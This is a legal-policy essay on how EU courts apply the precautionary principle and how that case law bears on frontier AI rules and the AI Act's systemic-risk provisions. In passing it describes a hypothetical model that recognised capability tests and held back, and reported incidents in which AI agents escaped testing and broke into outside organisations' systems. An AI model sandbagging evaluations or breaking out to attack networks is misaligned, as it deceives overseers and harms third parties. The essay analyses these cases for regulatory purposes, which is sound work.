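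In *Artegodan v Commission* (2002), the Court of First Instance described precaution as a general principle of EU law that protects public health, safety and the environment. It still ruled for the companies and annulled the Commission's orders to take several slimming drugs off the market, mainly because the Commission had no power to issue them. The court also held that, without new data, a change in doctors' opinion of how well the drugs worked did not justify withdrawing them.

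The conditions for precautionary measures come largely from the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). According to the European Commission, such measures should be:

- proportionate to the level of protection the authorities have chosen;
- non-discriminatory, and consistent with similar measures already taken;
- based on an examination of the benefits and costs of both action and inaction;
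- open to review as new scientific data arrive.

A measure may also make someone responsible for producing the missing evidence. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary, explains that consumers must normally show that a product is dangerous, except for products such as medicines, pesticides and food additives. Authorities acting under the precautionary principle may require the producer to prove there is no danger, but only after considering the individual case. The Communication is a policy document, not a law, but the courts have held the Commission to it.

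### The antibiotic and the scientific committee

The leading case concerns virginiamycin, an antibiotic made only by Pfizer. Farmers added small doses of it to feed because it made healthy animals grow faster. Doctors feared this would breed resistant bacteria, which could infect people or pass their resistance to bacteria in the human gut. Virginiamycin is closely related to a drug that doctors hoped to use when vancomycin, often the last effective treatment, failed.

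Denmark banned the antibiotic feed additive virginiamycin in January 1998, and the Commission asked the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition for its opinion. The committee replied that Denmark had produced no new evidence of resistance passing from animals to people, and that the additive posed no immediate risk to public health there. In December the Council nevertheless withdrew the authorisations for virginiamycin and three other antibiotics.

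In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the Court of First Instance upheld the ban but set two limits that later courts have kept. First, an authority may not act on a purely hypothetical risk, meaning a conjecture that nobody has verified scientifically. The available data must adequately support the existence of the risk but need not prove it conclusively. If conjecture were enough, an authority could ban any product, because scientists can never show that a product carries no risk at all.

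The other limit is that the risk assessment must be as thorough as the circumstances allow. The court gave independent experts the job of assessing the danger and political authorities the job of deciding how much risk society should accept. The authorities may set a demanding level of protection but may not insist on zero risk.

The Council had enough evidence to satisfy the first limit. Both sides accepted that antibiotics in feed can make bacteria in animals resistant, and it was biologically possible for that resistance to reach people. They disagreed about whether this happened in practice and whether it would make human infections harder to treat. The court held that the Council did not have to wait for an answer, because by then resistance might have spread too far to reverse.

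The committee's contrary opinion did not bind the Council. The court reasoned that scientists have expertise but no democratic mandate, so they cannot make the final decision. But an authority that rejects its experts' conclusions must give reasons at least as scientific as theirs. The Council did so by relying on parts of the committee's own analysis and on reports from bodies such as the World Health Organization that recommended phasing out such uses. The committee had also answered the narrower question of whether the additive posed an immediate risk in Denmark, which left open whether it could threaten the treatment of infections across Europe in ten years.

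The court found the ban proportionate because farmers could raise animals without growth promoters, as Swedish farmers had done since 1986, and because the Council allowed a six-month transition. An EU ban on all antibiotics used only to promote growth took effect in 2006.

Commentators disagreed about how strict the judgment was. Segnana's *Precautionary Principle* argued that the judges' review was thorough enough to prevent abuse. *Antibiotics, the Precautionary Principle and the Court of First Instance* criticised the judges for applying their own requirements leniently, including the requirement for a thorough risk assessment. The companion case, *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), supports this criticism. It concerned another of the four antibiotics, on which the Council had acted without a committee opinion. The court said that this was permissible only in exceptional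 circumstances, but accepted it in this case. Even so, the duty to answer contrary experts in scientific terms has practical value, because under *Pfizer* a regulator cannot ignore its own scientists without explanation, as it can public opinion.

### Bees and neonicotinoids

The courts applied these rules to pesticides in a dispute over neonicotinoids, a family of insecticides that farmers often apply as a coating on seeds. In March 2012 two studies in *Science* suggested that ordinary exposure could seriously affect colonies of honeybees and bumblebees. The Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to reassess three neonicotinoids by the end of the year. EFSA found high acute risks to bees from several uses, for example from dust blown off treated maize seed, and listed many gaps in the data. In May 2013 the Commission banned the three substances on around 100 crops, with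 some exceptions, and banned all amateur use.

Bayer and Syngenta, which made the insecticides, lost at the General Court in *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018). Only Bayer appealed, and it lost again at the Court of Justice in *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021).

Bayer complained that EFSA had worked too fast, and that more time would have allowed a better assessment, which might have shown that some of the suspected risks did not exist. The Court of Justice replied that nobody can demand an exhaustive assessment where the science is uncertain. The Commission did not have to wait for studies already under way or give Bayer time to carry out new ones.

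The Commission needed "solid and convincing evidence" that raised reasonable doubt about whether the insecticides still met the conditions for approval. Once it had produced that evidence, Bayer had to show that they did. Bayer wanted a higher standard for products already on the market, but the court applied the same standard to old and new products. In the benzene case, the US workplace agency had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. The Commission's task was easier because its evidence had to support only a reasonable doubt.

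This low standard depends on the EU's pesticide law, which requires a producer to show from the start that its product meets the approval conditions. One condition is that the product has no unacceptable effects on bee colony survival. Everyone accepted that harm to individual bees was linked to harm to the colony, but nobody knew how many bees had to die before a colony was in danger. The court let the Commission act without knowing that number.

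The company also argued that parts of the ban rested on hypothetical risks, because EFSA had assessed only seed treatments and granules. The rulings on the other uses show how far a regulator can go beyond its evidence.

| Use or route | What the Commission relied on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf sprays that fall on the soil, where roots absorb them | A plausible route into the plant, similar to that of the assessed uses | The Commission could assume a similar risk |
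| Leaf sprays that move down through the plant from the leaves | Weak studies on both sides | The Commission could not assume a similar risk |
| Amateur use outdoors | A survey in which 34% of people read pesticide labels only sometimes or never | Ban upheld |
| Amateur use indoors | The likelihood that some buyers would use the products outdoors | Ban upheld |

The court upheld the ban on leaf sprays solely because of the soil route. A regulator may therefore extend a finding from a tested use to an untested one, but must identify a credible way for the same harm to occur.

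Neither side had proved how often amateurs would misuse the insecticides. The Court of Justice accepted that amateurs were more likely than professionals to ignore instructions, since nobody supervises them, and that the insecticides were highly toxic to bees. Deciding how much of that risk to accept was a political choice. The Fifth Circuit took a different view in the 2026 case about paint-stripping solvents, holding that the EPA could not assume workers would go without protective equipment.

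After the ruling, a Bayer spokesperson told Insurance Journal (2021) that it seemed to give the Commission "almost carte blanche" to review approvals on the slightest evidence. That fairly describes the power to start a review, because the court held that the Commission may do so at any time, even without new scientific knowledge. It is a less fair description of the standard for restricting a product, because the Commission had EFSA's findings of high risk, and the General Court had rejected one of the Commission's two theories about leaf sprays.

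Precaution gives less protection if the review is late, because a product whose safety is in doubt can stay on sale for years until the review is finished. Pesticide approvals expire unless the EU renews them, but the Commission can extend an approval if the reassessment is delayed for reasons beyond the producer's control. The Commission extended the approval of boscalid, a fungicide, for the second time in May 2019, six months after Slovakia and France had published a draft assessment (*Pollinis France v Commission*, 2025).

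### Measures that the courts struck down

On the day it upheld the neonicotinoid restrictions, the General Court annulled most of a similar measure against fipronil, another insecticide. BASF, which made fipronil, won mainly because the Commission had not first assessed what the restrictions would cost or achieve (General Court of the European Union, *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions*, 2018). The Commission had promised such an assessment in its 2000 Communication, and the judges treated it as part of the principle of proportionality.

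The Commission had done very little more for the neonicotinoids. In an annex to an internal note, it mentioned an industry study of the economic effects and admitted that it lacked a complete picture of the alternative pesticides. Bayer called this a four-point summary. The General Court replied that the Commission only had to find out the likely effects of acting and not acting, and take them into account. It did not need a formal report or precise figures, which are usually impossible to calculate when the science is uncertain. A few paragraphs in an internal note therefore decided whether the Commission won or lost. An American court required far more for the first asbestos ban, a product-by-product comparison.

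A measure can also fail because the regulator misread its evidence. Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint and many other products. In 2016 France proposed that the EU classify it as a carcinogen when inhaled, and in 2019 the Commission classified certain powders as *suspected* carcinogens, so they had to carry a warning.

The classification relied heavily on the Heinrich study, in which rats inhaled the dust and developed lung tumours. If a rat's lungs hold more dust than they can clear, tumours may result from the overload and not from the chemical itself. The Commission's expert committee therefore had to estimate how full the lungs had been. Fine particles of titanium dioxide form loose clumps that take up more room than the same weight of solid particles. Clumps that are half as dense, for example, fill twice the space. Chambers' *Titanium dioxide* explains that the General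 Court annulled the classification in 2022 because the committee had not properly considered this.

France and the Commission appealed. The Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, recommended reversing the judgment (Mondaq, *Titanium dioxide*), but the judges upheld it. The court said in a press release (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification*, 2025) that the General Court had gone too far by deciding for itself whether the committee's density figure was appropriate, which was a question for scientists. The classification was still invalid because the committee had not considered all the relevant factors when it assessed the study.

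Judges may therefore ask whether the experts considered an important factor, but may not replace the experts' figure with their own. The line is hard to draw in practice, because a judge needs to understand a good deal about how dust behaves in rats' lungs to know that clumping matters. Bailleux argues that the court's distinctions show it is reluctant to genuinely review the science. The outcome was still a serious defeat for the Commission. It came nine years after France's proposal and concerned a measure that only required a warning.

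A similar omission decided an earlier case about coal-tar pitch. The Commission had classified the pitch as toxic to aquatic life by adding up the toxicity of its ingredients, without accounting for the fact that hardly any of the pitch dissolves in water. The Court of Justice confirmed in 2017 that this was an error. According to Lexgo's *The Court of Justice dismisses the appeal brought by the Commission*, companies had previously almost always lost such cases because the courts deferred to the authorities on complex science.

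Classifying a chemical requires evidence about its properties, so doubt about its safety is not enough by itself. The authorities' attempt to label titanium dioxide powder as a suspected carcinogen failed. A food additive, however, must be shown to be safe, so the authorities could act on doubt about its use in food. In 2021 EFSA said it could no longer consider titanium dioxide safe as a food additive because it could not rule out damage to DNA, and the EU banned that use in 2022.

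### A limit set by the legislature

The courts are more lenient when the Parliament and the Council set a limit themselves. The main example is a case about MMT, a manganese compound that raises the octane rating of petrol, as lead once did. A 2009 directive limited MMT to 6 milligrams of manganese per litre of fuel from 2011 and 2 milligrams from 2014. It also required a label on fuel containing metallic additives. The main producer, Afton Chemical, had grown out of the Ethyl Corporation, which had fought the American limits on lead.

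Afton seemed to have a strong case. The Commission's impact assessment had recommended neither a ban nor a numerical limit. A parliamentary committee had called for a complete ban without giving a scientific basis. No public or independent body had assessed MMT's effects on health, and the industry studies reached different conclusions depending on whether car makers or MMT makers had produced them.

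In *Afton Chemical Limited v Secretary of State for Transport* (2010), the Court of Justice upheld both the limit and the label. It asked whether the legislature had made a "manifest error of assessment", meaning an obvious mistake, and said that judges may not replace the legislature's view of complex scientific facts with their own. But the institutions had to show that they had actually exercised their judgment by considering all the relevant factors. A US legislature does not have to show this under rational-basis review, where the court can supply its own reason for the law.

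The institutions met this requirement rather easily. The Parliament cited a workshop on MMT where Afton had spoken and a Canadian car-industry study that appeared after the Commission finished its assessment. Afton had asked to see the scientific evidence but received no documents about the risks of MMT. The Court of Justice answered that the studies were publicly available, so nobody could claim that the legislature had ignored them. This inference is weak, because public availability shows only that legislators could have read the studies.

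The court also explained how to apply the precautionary principle when studies conflict. The legislature must first identify the possible harm and then assess the risk using the most reliable data and the latest research. If the results are inconclusive, but real harm to public health remains likely *should the risk materialise*, restrictions are justified as long as they are objective and non-discriminatory. This condition concerns the severity of the harm if it occurs, not its probability. Severity is also one half of the sliding scale in the American lead case, but the EU court did not require the legislature to weigh it against probability.

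Afton objected that no science supported the exact figures of 6 and 2 milligrams. The court agreed that the figures had no precise basis but did not fault them for it, because nobody can calculate the right limit for a harm whose nature is uncertain. It mattered that the limits were provisional. The directive required the Commission to develop a test method and report by the end of 2012, after which the limit could fall to zero or rise, depending on the results.

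Finally, the limit had to be proportionate. A measure must be suitable for its aim and go no further than necessary, the authorities must choose the least onerous of several suitable measures, and the disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim. The requirement to choose the least onerous measure resembles the "least burdensome" test that defeated the first asbestos ban in the United States, but where legislators make political, economic and social choices, the EU court strikes a measure down only if it is *manifestly* inappropriate. Afton could not show that the limit was. It sold less than 0.5% of the world's MMT in the EU, and less than 0.1% of EU fuel contained metallic additives.

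The courts apply the same lenient review when campaigners argue that EU law is too weak. In *Blaise* (2019), activists accused of damaging containers of glyphosate weedkiller in French shops argued that the EU's pesticide law was not precautionary enough, partly because producers supply most of the safety studies. The Court of Justice found no manifest error (Steptoe's *The Court of Justice of the EU rules that the pre-market approval*). The General Court later dismissed a case in which the campaign group PAN Europe used the precautionary principle to challenge the renewed approval of an insecticide (Cuatrecasas' *Case Law* (2024)).

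### Does precaution condemn every choice?

Cass Sunstein, the former head of OIRA, makes the best-known objection to the principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argues that regulation also creates risks, so a principle that forbids taking risks without proof of safety forbids both regulating and doing nothing. If a government keeps a new drug off the market until it is sure the drug is safe, patients the drug would have saved may die. In his view, people think the principle gives clear advice because they notice vivid or unfamiliar dangers and overlook the dangers of the alternative.

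This is a good argument against a rule of "never accept an unproven risk", which would forbid both a suspect insecticide and a replacement whose effects were equally uncertain. EU law has no such rule. The treaty requires the institutions to consider the costs of acting and of not acting, and the Commission lost the fipronil case because it had not done so. Measures must also be proportionate and open to review. Most formulations of the principle permit authorities to act but do not require it, so an authority that sees danger on both sides may choose whether to act.

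The EU version avoids the paralysis that Sunstein describes, but it gives the regulator little help in choosing. The regulator decides how much risk is acceptable, and the court mainly checks that it had evidence and considered the consequences. It therefore matters how carefully courts examine the dangers of the alternative. The General Court did not examine them very carefully in the neonicotinoid case, where it let the ban stand even though the Commission had no complete picture of what farmers would spray instead. By contrast, the Fifth Circuit struck down the first asbestos ban partly because the EPA had not answered evidence about dangerous substitutes.

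The principle can also oblige regulators to act, despite the word "may". In the same case the General Court said that precaution requires the Commission to withdraw or amend a pesticide's approval if new data overturn the finding that it was safe. Sunstein's objection therefore still applies to part of EU practice, because a court can require action against one danger without requiring equal attention to the danger that replaces it.

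Sunstein himself would keep a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as regulators also consider the downsides of precautions. The EU courts require something close to this in theory, although they apply it to much smaller dangers.

### The example rule as an EU measure

Suppose the AI Act, which has its own thresholds, did not exist and the EU adopted the example rule. The result in court would depend partly on whether the Parliament and the Council passed the rule as legislation or gave the Commission the power to adopt it.

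The precautionary principle covers health, safety and the environment. An engineered virus clearly threatens health, as does a cyber-attack on a hospital or a water supply. A cyber-attack that only steals money does not, so the EU would be wise to justify the hacking part of the rule by citing attacks that endanger people.

The hacking part should satisfy the limit on hypothetical risk. The Zero Energy tests and the break-in at Hugging Face are evidence that models can attack networks, so the danger is more than conjecture. A developer would object that the tests used models without safeguards, while the public would get a model with them. The regulator could answer as the Commission did about leaf sprays, by showing how the same harm could occur. The British testers have a record of getting past safeguards, so the released model could credibly do the same harm as the tested one. The regulator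 would not have to prove how many people would misuse a model, just as the Commission did not have to prove how many gardeners would be careless.

The biological part is closer to the limit. Everyone accepted that neonicotinoids could kill individual bees, but the effect on colonies was uncertain. With biological weapons, people still disagree about the first step, whether a model gives a novice much practical help in the laboratory. Under *Pfizer*, the regulator could act despite the laboratory trial that found no significant benefit to novices, but it would have to give scientific reasons for discounting the result, such as the trial's small size, and offer positive evidence, such as newer laboratory results. If the only evidence were developers' statements that they cannot rule out the risk, the risk would look hypothetical.

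Under this case law, an AI regulator would need an assessment by independent experts before it acted. It could set them a deadline, as the Commission did for EFSA, and would not have to wait for better tests, which suits a technology whose tests go out of date within months. After the titanium dioxide ruling, however, the assessment could not leave out awkward details. If it relied on Zero Energy, it would have to discuss the absence of human defenders and the misconfigured router that made it easier for the models to get started. The experts could still conclude that the test was reliable, and a court could not replace their conclusion with its own.

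The Commission would also have to examine the rule's drawbacks, including the lost value of models that people could not use and the chance that users would switch to less safe ones. Withholding a model could deprive companies of a tool for finding flaws in their own networks, which is the kind of trade-off Sunstein has in mind. A brief but genuine comparison of benefits and drawbacks would probably be enough, whereas White House review of the same rule would require a detailed analysis.

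The duty to withhold would be harder to defend as proportionate than the duty to test. The Commission would have to explain why it had not chosen to allow release to vetted customers, which would be less onerous. The Parliament and the Council would have more freedom, since a court would intervene only if withholding were manifestly inappropriate.

*Afton* would help to defend the figure of 10^26 operations and the test score that triggers the duty to withhold, because the manganese limits in that case also lacked a precise scientific basis. But those limits were temporary and tied to a programme for developing a better test. The example rule has no such provision, and adding a date for reviewing both numbers would make it considerably easier to defend.

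If the rule were legislation, a developer would also normally have to challenge it in a national court and ask that court to refer the question to the Court of Justice, rather than sue directly in the EU courts. Afton's challenge reached Luxembourg by referral from an English court because the MMT limit applied to every producer, not to Afton in particular. Only a few companies train models above 10^26 operations, but the Court of Justice said that companies do not gain a right to sue directly just because they can be identified.

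## The EU AI Act's rules for models with systemic risk

Because the EU passed the AI Act in 2024, a court in Luxembourg could judge frontier AI rules under that law as well as under general principles. The Act covers many uses of AI, and its chapter on general-purpose models places the heaviest duties on developers of models "with systemic risk". A developer can have these duties even if no one has shown that its model is dangerous. The European Commission, which enforces the chapter through its AI Office, needs more evidence to intervene against a particular model than it needs to impose these duties.

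### The definition of systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", for example from a model's developer to companies that build products on it and to their customers.

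The Act also defines "risk" as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. This wording appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A rare but very severe harm can therefore count, as it could in the American leaded petrol case. Neither definition sets a minimum size or probability, whereas California's SB 53 sets a minimum number of casualties or cost of damage.

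The examples in Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, include major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors, and the spread of false or discriminatory content. The recital also lists offensive hacking and models that make it easier to develop weapons, so both dangers in the example rule fit the definition.

The words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" exclude some harms. According to Recital 111, high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. If a small, old model can write fraudulent emails as convincing as a frontier model's, the frontier model's developer could argue that fraudulent emails are not a systemic risk.

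### The presumption at 10^25 operations

The European Commission's official text of *Article 51*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission therefore does not have to prove that such a model is unusually capable or that its capabilities are dangerous. The example rule's threshold is ten times higher, so every model it covers is already above the EU's threshold.

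Recital 111 calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". It adds that people may understand a model's full capabilities only after it is on the market. That is a good reason to start with a number the developer can calculate before release, even if it is a poor measure of danger.

According to the European Commission's public guidance, the developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. None of these duties requires the developer to get the Commission's permission before releasing the model.

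Article 52 lets a developer contest the classification. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may submit with the notification "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risks. If the arguments do not persuade the Commission, the classification stands. The EU legislature has thus given developers a burden similar to the one Justice Stevens would not place on industry in the benzene case, where he declined to make industry prove that a safe level existed because Congress had not required it to.

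Suppose a company trains a language model with 100 billion parameters (its weights) on 13 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so this run takes 7.8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. But the count also includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, which take another 3 × 10^24. The total is 1.08 × 10^25, so the presumption applies.

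The company built the model for translation and customer service, and it sends the Commission the results of ten capability tests. On eight, the model scores far below the best models on sale. Its scores on the other two, hacking and biology, are also low, but the evaluators suspect that the model recognised the tests and held back, so they call those results inconclusive.

If the Commission had to prove that the model had high-impact capabilities, it would lose, because none of the ten tests found any. Since the company has the burden of proof, the two inconclusive results give the Commission a reason to reject the company's arguments. The company could repeat the tests with better methods, but Article 52 provides only for arguments submitted with the notification. The article also does not suspend the company's duties while the Commission decides. A developer that expects to contest its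 classification should therefore finish its tests before it crosses the threshold.

The company would have a good case if its results on all ten tests were clear. The standard for high-impact capabilities rises whenever someone releases a better model. A model trained with slightly more than 10^25 operations could have been among the world's strongest in 2023, but it would probably be well behind the leading models at the end of 2026.

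If a model is below the threshold, the burden of proof is on the Commission. It may designate the model as having systemic risk only after finding that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the kinds of input and output. Under the annex, a model is also presumed to have a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Without the synthetic data and fine-tuning, the company in the example would have had none of the systemic-risk duties unless the Commission had made this finding about its model.

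According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the Commission's guidelines confirm that a developer has the right to contest a designation. The developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons. Article 52 gives this right only to developers whose models the Commission has designated, and does not mention those that tried and failed to rebut the presumption.

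### From an alert to an order

The Commission has several powers over general-purpose models, and the later steps mostly require more evidence.

| Step | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | The Commission needs the information to assess whether the developer complies |
| Alert from the scientific panel (Article 90) | "Reason to suspect" a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for classification |
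| Evaluation (Article 92) | The information gathered so far is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating systemic risks |
| Order to reduce a risk (Article 93) | An evaluation has produced "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Urgent interim measure (procedural rules of July 2026) | A risk of serious damage, and a "prima facie finding" that the developer has broken the Act |

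The scientific panel is a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under Article 90, they must give the facts and reasons behind an alert, but they do not have to show that the risk is probable. The implementing rules, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025), give the office two weeks to process an alert and let it close the matter without action.

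The AI Office can also start an evaluation without an alert. Article 92 requires it only to consult a board of member state representatives first. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the procedural rules, lets the Commission demand a model's source code and weights, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. With that access, the Commission could test a model with and without its safeguards. That would fill the largest gap in the Zero Energy tests, which covered only models without safeguards.

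Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk, for example by strengthening its safeguards, only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The next clause, which covers restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, does not include this condition. On a literal reading, the Commission could therefore take a model off the market without the evaluation it would need to ask for stronger safeguards. A court would probably reject that reading, because the principle of proportionality requires stronger reasons for a harsher measure. The clause may be intended partly for developers that refuse to comply with the Act, for whom a finding about risk would be irrelevant.

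The Act does not define "serious and substantiated concern". "Substantiated" must exclude conjecture, but a "concern" is less than proof that the risk exists. The standard is therefore probably higher than the scientific panel's "reason to suspect" and lower than the American preponderance standard. The danger need not be imminent, as it would have to be for the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders. Article 93 sets no expiry date for measures.

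Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures, but a developer that refuses can be fined. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The developer may also offer commitments to reduce the risk, which the Commission can make binding before closing the case. Many developers would probably prefer offering commitments to a public dispute, and if they did so, no court would test the Commission's evidence.

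The interim measures in the procedural rules are faster, and can include keeping a model off the market. But they require an apparent breach of the Act, so the Commission could not use them against a dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule. They may also be open to legal challenge. The Commission adopted the rules under two provisions of the Act, which let it settle the details of evaluations and of proceedings that may end in a fine. A developer could argue that neither provision covers stopping a model before those proceedings begin, and the Commission lost the slimming-drugs case mainly because it lacked the power to act. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model and that the procedural rules only let it do so sooner.

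### Precaution and the Code of Practice

The precautionary principle appears in the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act's articles on general-purpose models, but not in the articles themselves. Independent experts drafted the Code with advice from companies, academics and campaign groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter recognise the principle's importance for systemic risks that science cannot yet fully assess. They also accept that they should consider trends in research and adoption when identifying risks.

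A signatory therefore cannot ignore a danger just because its current model has not displayed it, if the trend suggests that the next one will. The Code does not change what the Commission must show under Article 93, but the EU courts could still use the principle to interpret that article.

Signing the Code also makes compliance easier to prove. Developers that follow neither an approved code nor a European standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", according to a copy of the amended text titled *General-purpose AI models*. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it had to be ready to show that its own methods were adequate, while signatories could point to the Code.

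The safety chapter partly resembles the example rule. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. In most cases it must also use outside evaluators, and it promises to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Under the example rule, the government sets the level at which a developer must withhold its model, whereas the Code lets the developer set its own level and decide whether the model reaches it.

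Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, objects to this arrangement because the companies that create the risks help define them. He expects the companies to favour risks that engineers can measure, and points out that a draft of the Code moved risks to fundamental rights from the compulsory list to an optional one. The four compulsory risks in the final version are consistent with his prediction. But a regulator that excluded developers would lose much of the available expertise, and the Commission can check developers' judgments through its own evaluations. How well these checks work will depend on how many evaluations the AI Office has the staff to run.

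### The evidence behind the law

The Commission had little evidence of harm from AI when it proposed the Act in 2021. It admitted in its own assessment that robust evidence was scarce, partly because nobody had a system for monitoring such harm. It relied heavily on public consultations, which used closed questions and suggested some of the answers. The Parliament and the Council then added prohibited practices and high-risk uses with little explanation. The legal scholars Grozdanovski and De Cooman concluded that the regulators showed little interest in statistical evidence when they chose which risks to cover.

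These criticisms are mostly about the Act's lists of prohibited and high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring and policing. The legislative record contains even less support for the rules on general-purpose models. As Carey recounts, legislators added systemic risk late in the negotiations, after ChatGPT was released. The Commission's original impact assessment therefore could not have examined the 10^25 threshold.

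The lack of data also supports the duties to test models and report incidents, because these duties generate evidence. Casper and his co-authors give the same reason for disclosure rules in general. The lack of data does not help justify a ban, which stops a use without generating much evidence about it.

A further objection is that the Act has no provision for developers to weigh AI's benefits against its systemic risks. EU law on medical devices, by contrast, lets a manufacturer accept some risks if the benefits outweigh them. The courts would partly make up for this if the Commission tried to restrict a model, because the principle of proportionality would require the Commission to consider what users would lose.

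In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. In its proposal, the European Commission cited a public consultation, a call for evidence, a "reality check" with affected organisations and a panel of small businesses. These are good sources of evidence on how hard the law is to follow but not on how dangerous AI models are, which was reasonable for amendments meant to simplify the Act. The amendments left the 10^25 threshold and the wording of Article 93 unchanged.

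### Does the Act turn uncertainty into a legal category?

Carey's main argument is that "systemic risk" stands in for the fact that nobody knows what general-purpose models will do, rather than describing a known danger, and that the Act therefore makes this uncertainty a permanent part of the law. Whether a model has high-impact capabilities depends on a comparison with the most advanced models, which keep changing, and people can often judge this only after release. The compute threshold is equally provisional. Carey argues that these tests therefore give developers no clear guidance in advance, and that they leave unclear what harm the law is meant to prevent.

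Carey compares the Act to EU rules on the mesh of fishing nets, which were meant to protect stocks by letting small fish escape. Experts later questioned whether catching the largest fish was damaging the stock's ability to produce more large fish. A law based on the science of its time may continue to apply after scientists change their minds. To avoid this, the AI Act requires the Commission to update the Act's thresholds, but Carey argues that updates always come after the technology has changed.

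He also criticises training compute as a measure of danger. A model below the threshold could be dangerous if someone used it to run critical infrastructure, while one above it might be harmless. Developers can also improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers questions, which does not count as training.

The last two points are correct, but the Commission can designate smaller models individually, so the Act does not assume that they are safe. It is also not unusual for the law to act on uncertainty. The precautionary principle exists for that purpose, and the EU's antibiotics ban was also based on incomplete science. But the Council feared a specific harm from antibiotics, resistant infections, whereas systemic risk covers harms as different as pandemics and disinformation.

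A vague category is tolerable when it leads only to testing and reporting, but it would be a bigger problem if the Commission relied on it to stop a company from selling its product. Article 93 does not expressly require an evaluation before such an order, but to persuade a court, the Commission would probably have to say which harm it feared and what evidence it had. Carey does not argue that general-purpose models should go unregulated, and a more specific list of harms would address much of his criticism.

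### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

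According to Mondaq, the Commission sent one set of requests about safety, security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. It sent another to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the Commission had publicly confirmed writing to more than 30 companies by 1 September. Article 91 did not require the Commission to suspect any of them of creating a danger.

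The requests that matter most for frontier AI concern two sets of break-ins during the summer, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's models entered the systems of three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that the two companies had voluntarily supplied documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The Commission is also building secure facilities to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

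Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models when the break-ins happened, so they could rely on this exemption.

The Commission could argue that the exemption does not apply because it excludes "testing in real world conditions" and the agents reached real companies, but that phrase more naturally describes tests that a developer plans to run outside the laboratory than an escape from a closed test. The Commission would have a better argument if any of the models involved was already on sale in the EU, because the exemption covers only activity before a model goes on the market. It could also ask whether the break-ins revealed weaknesses in how the companies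 assessed risks in models they were selling.

To fine a developer, the Commission would have to prove that the developer broke the Act, for example by failing to assess a systemic risk properly, but not that the model was likely to cause a disaster. The break-ins would be strong evidence that something had gone wrong with the companies' controls, but weaker evidence that the companies had breached a duty that applied at the time.

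The Commission might open formal investigations of both companies in December 2026 or January 2027, according to unnamed Bloomberg sources cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. A spokesperson said the Commission had sent only information requests and was assessing the answers. These powers took effect recently, and the EU courts do not appear to have ruled on them yet.

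### A challenge to the compute threshold

A developer could probably challenge the 10^25 threshold only indirectly. The time limit for suing over the Act itself passed in 2024, and few companies would have had standing. But if the Commission rejected a developer's arguments under Article 52, the developer could challenge that decision in the General Court and argue that the threshold is invalid.

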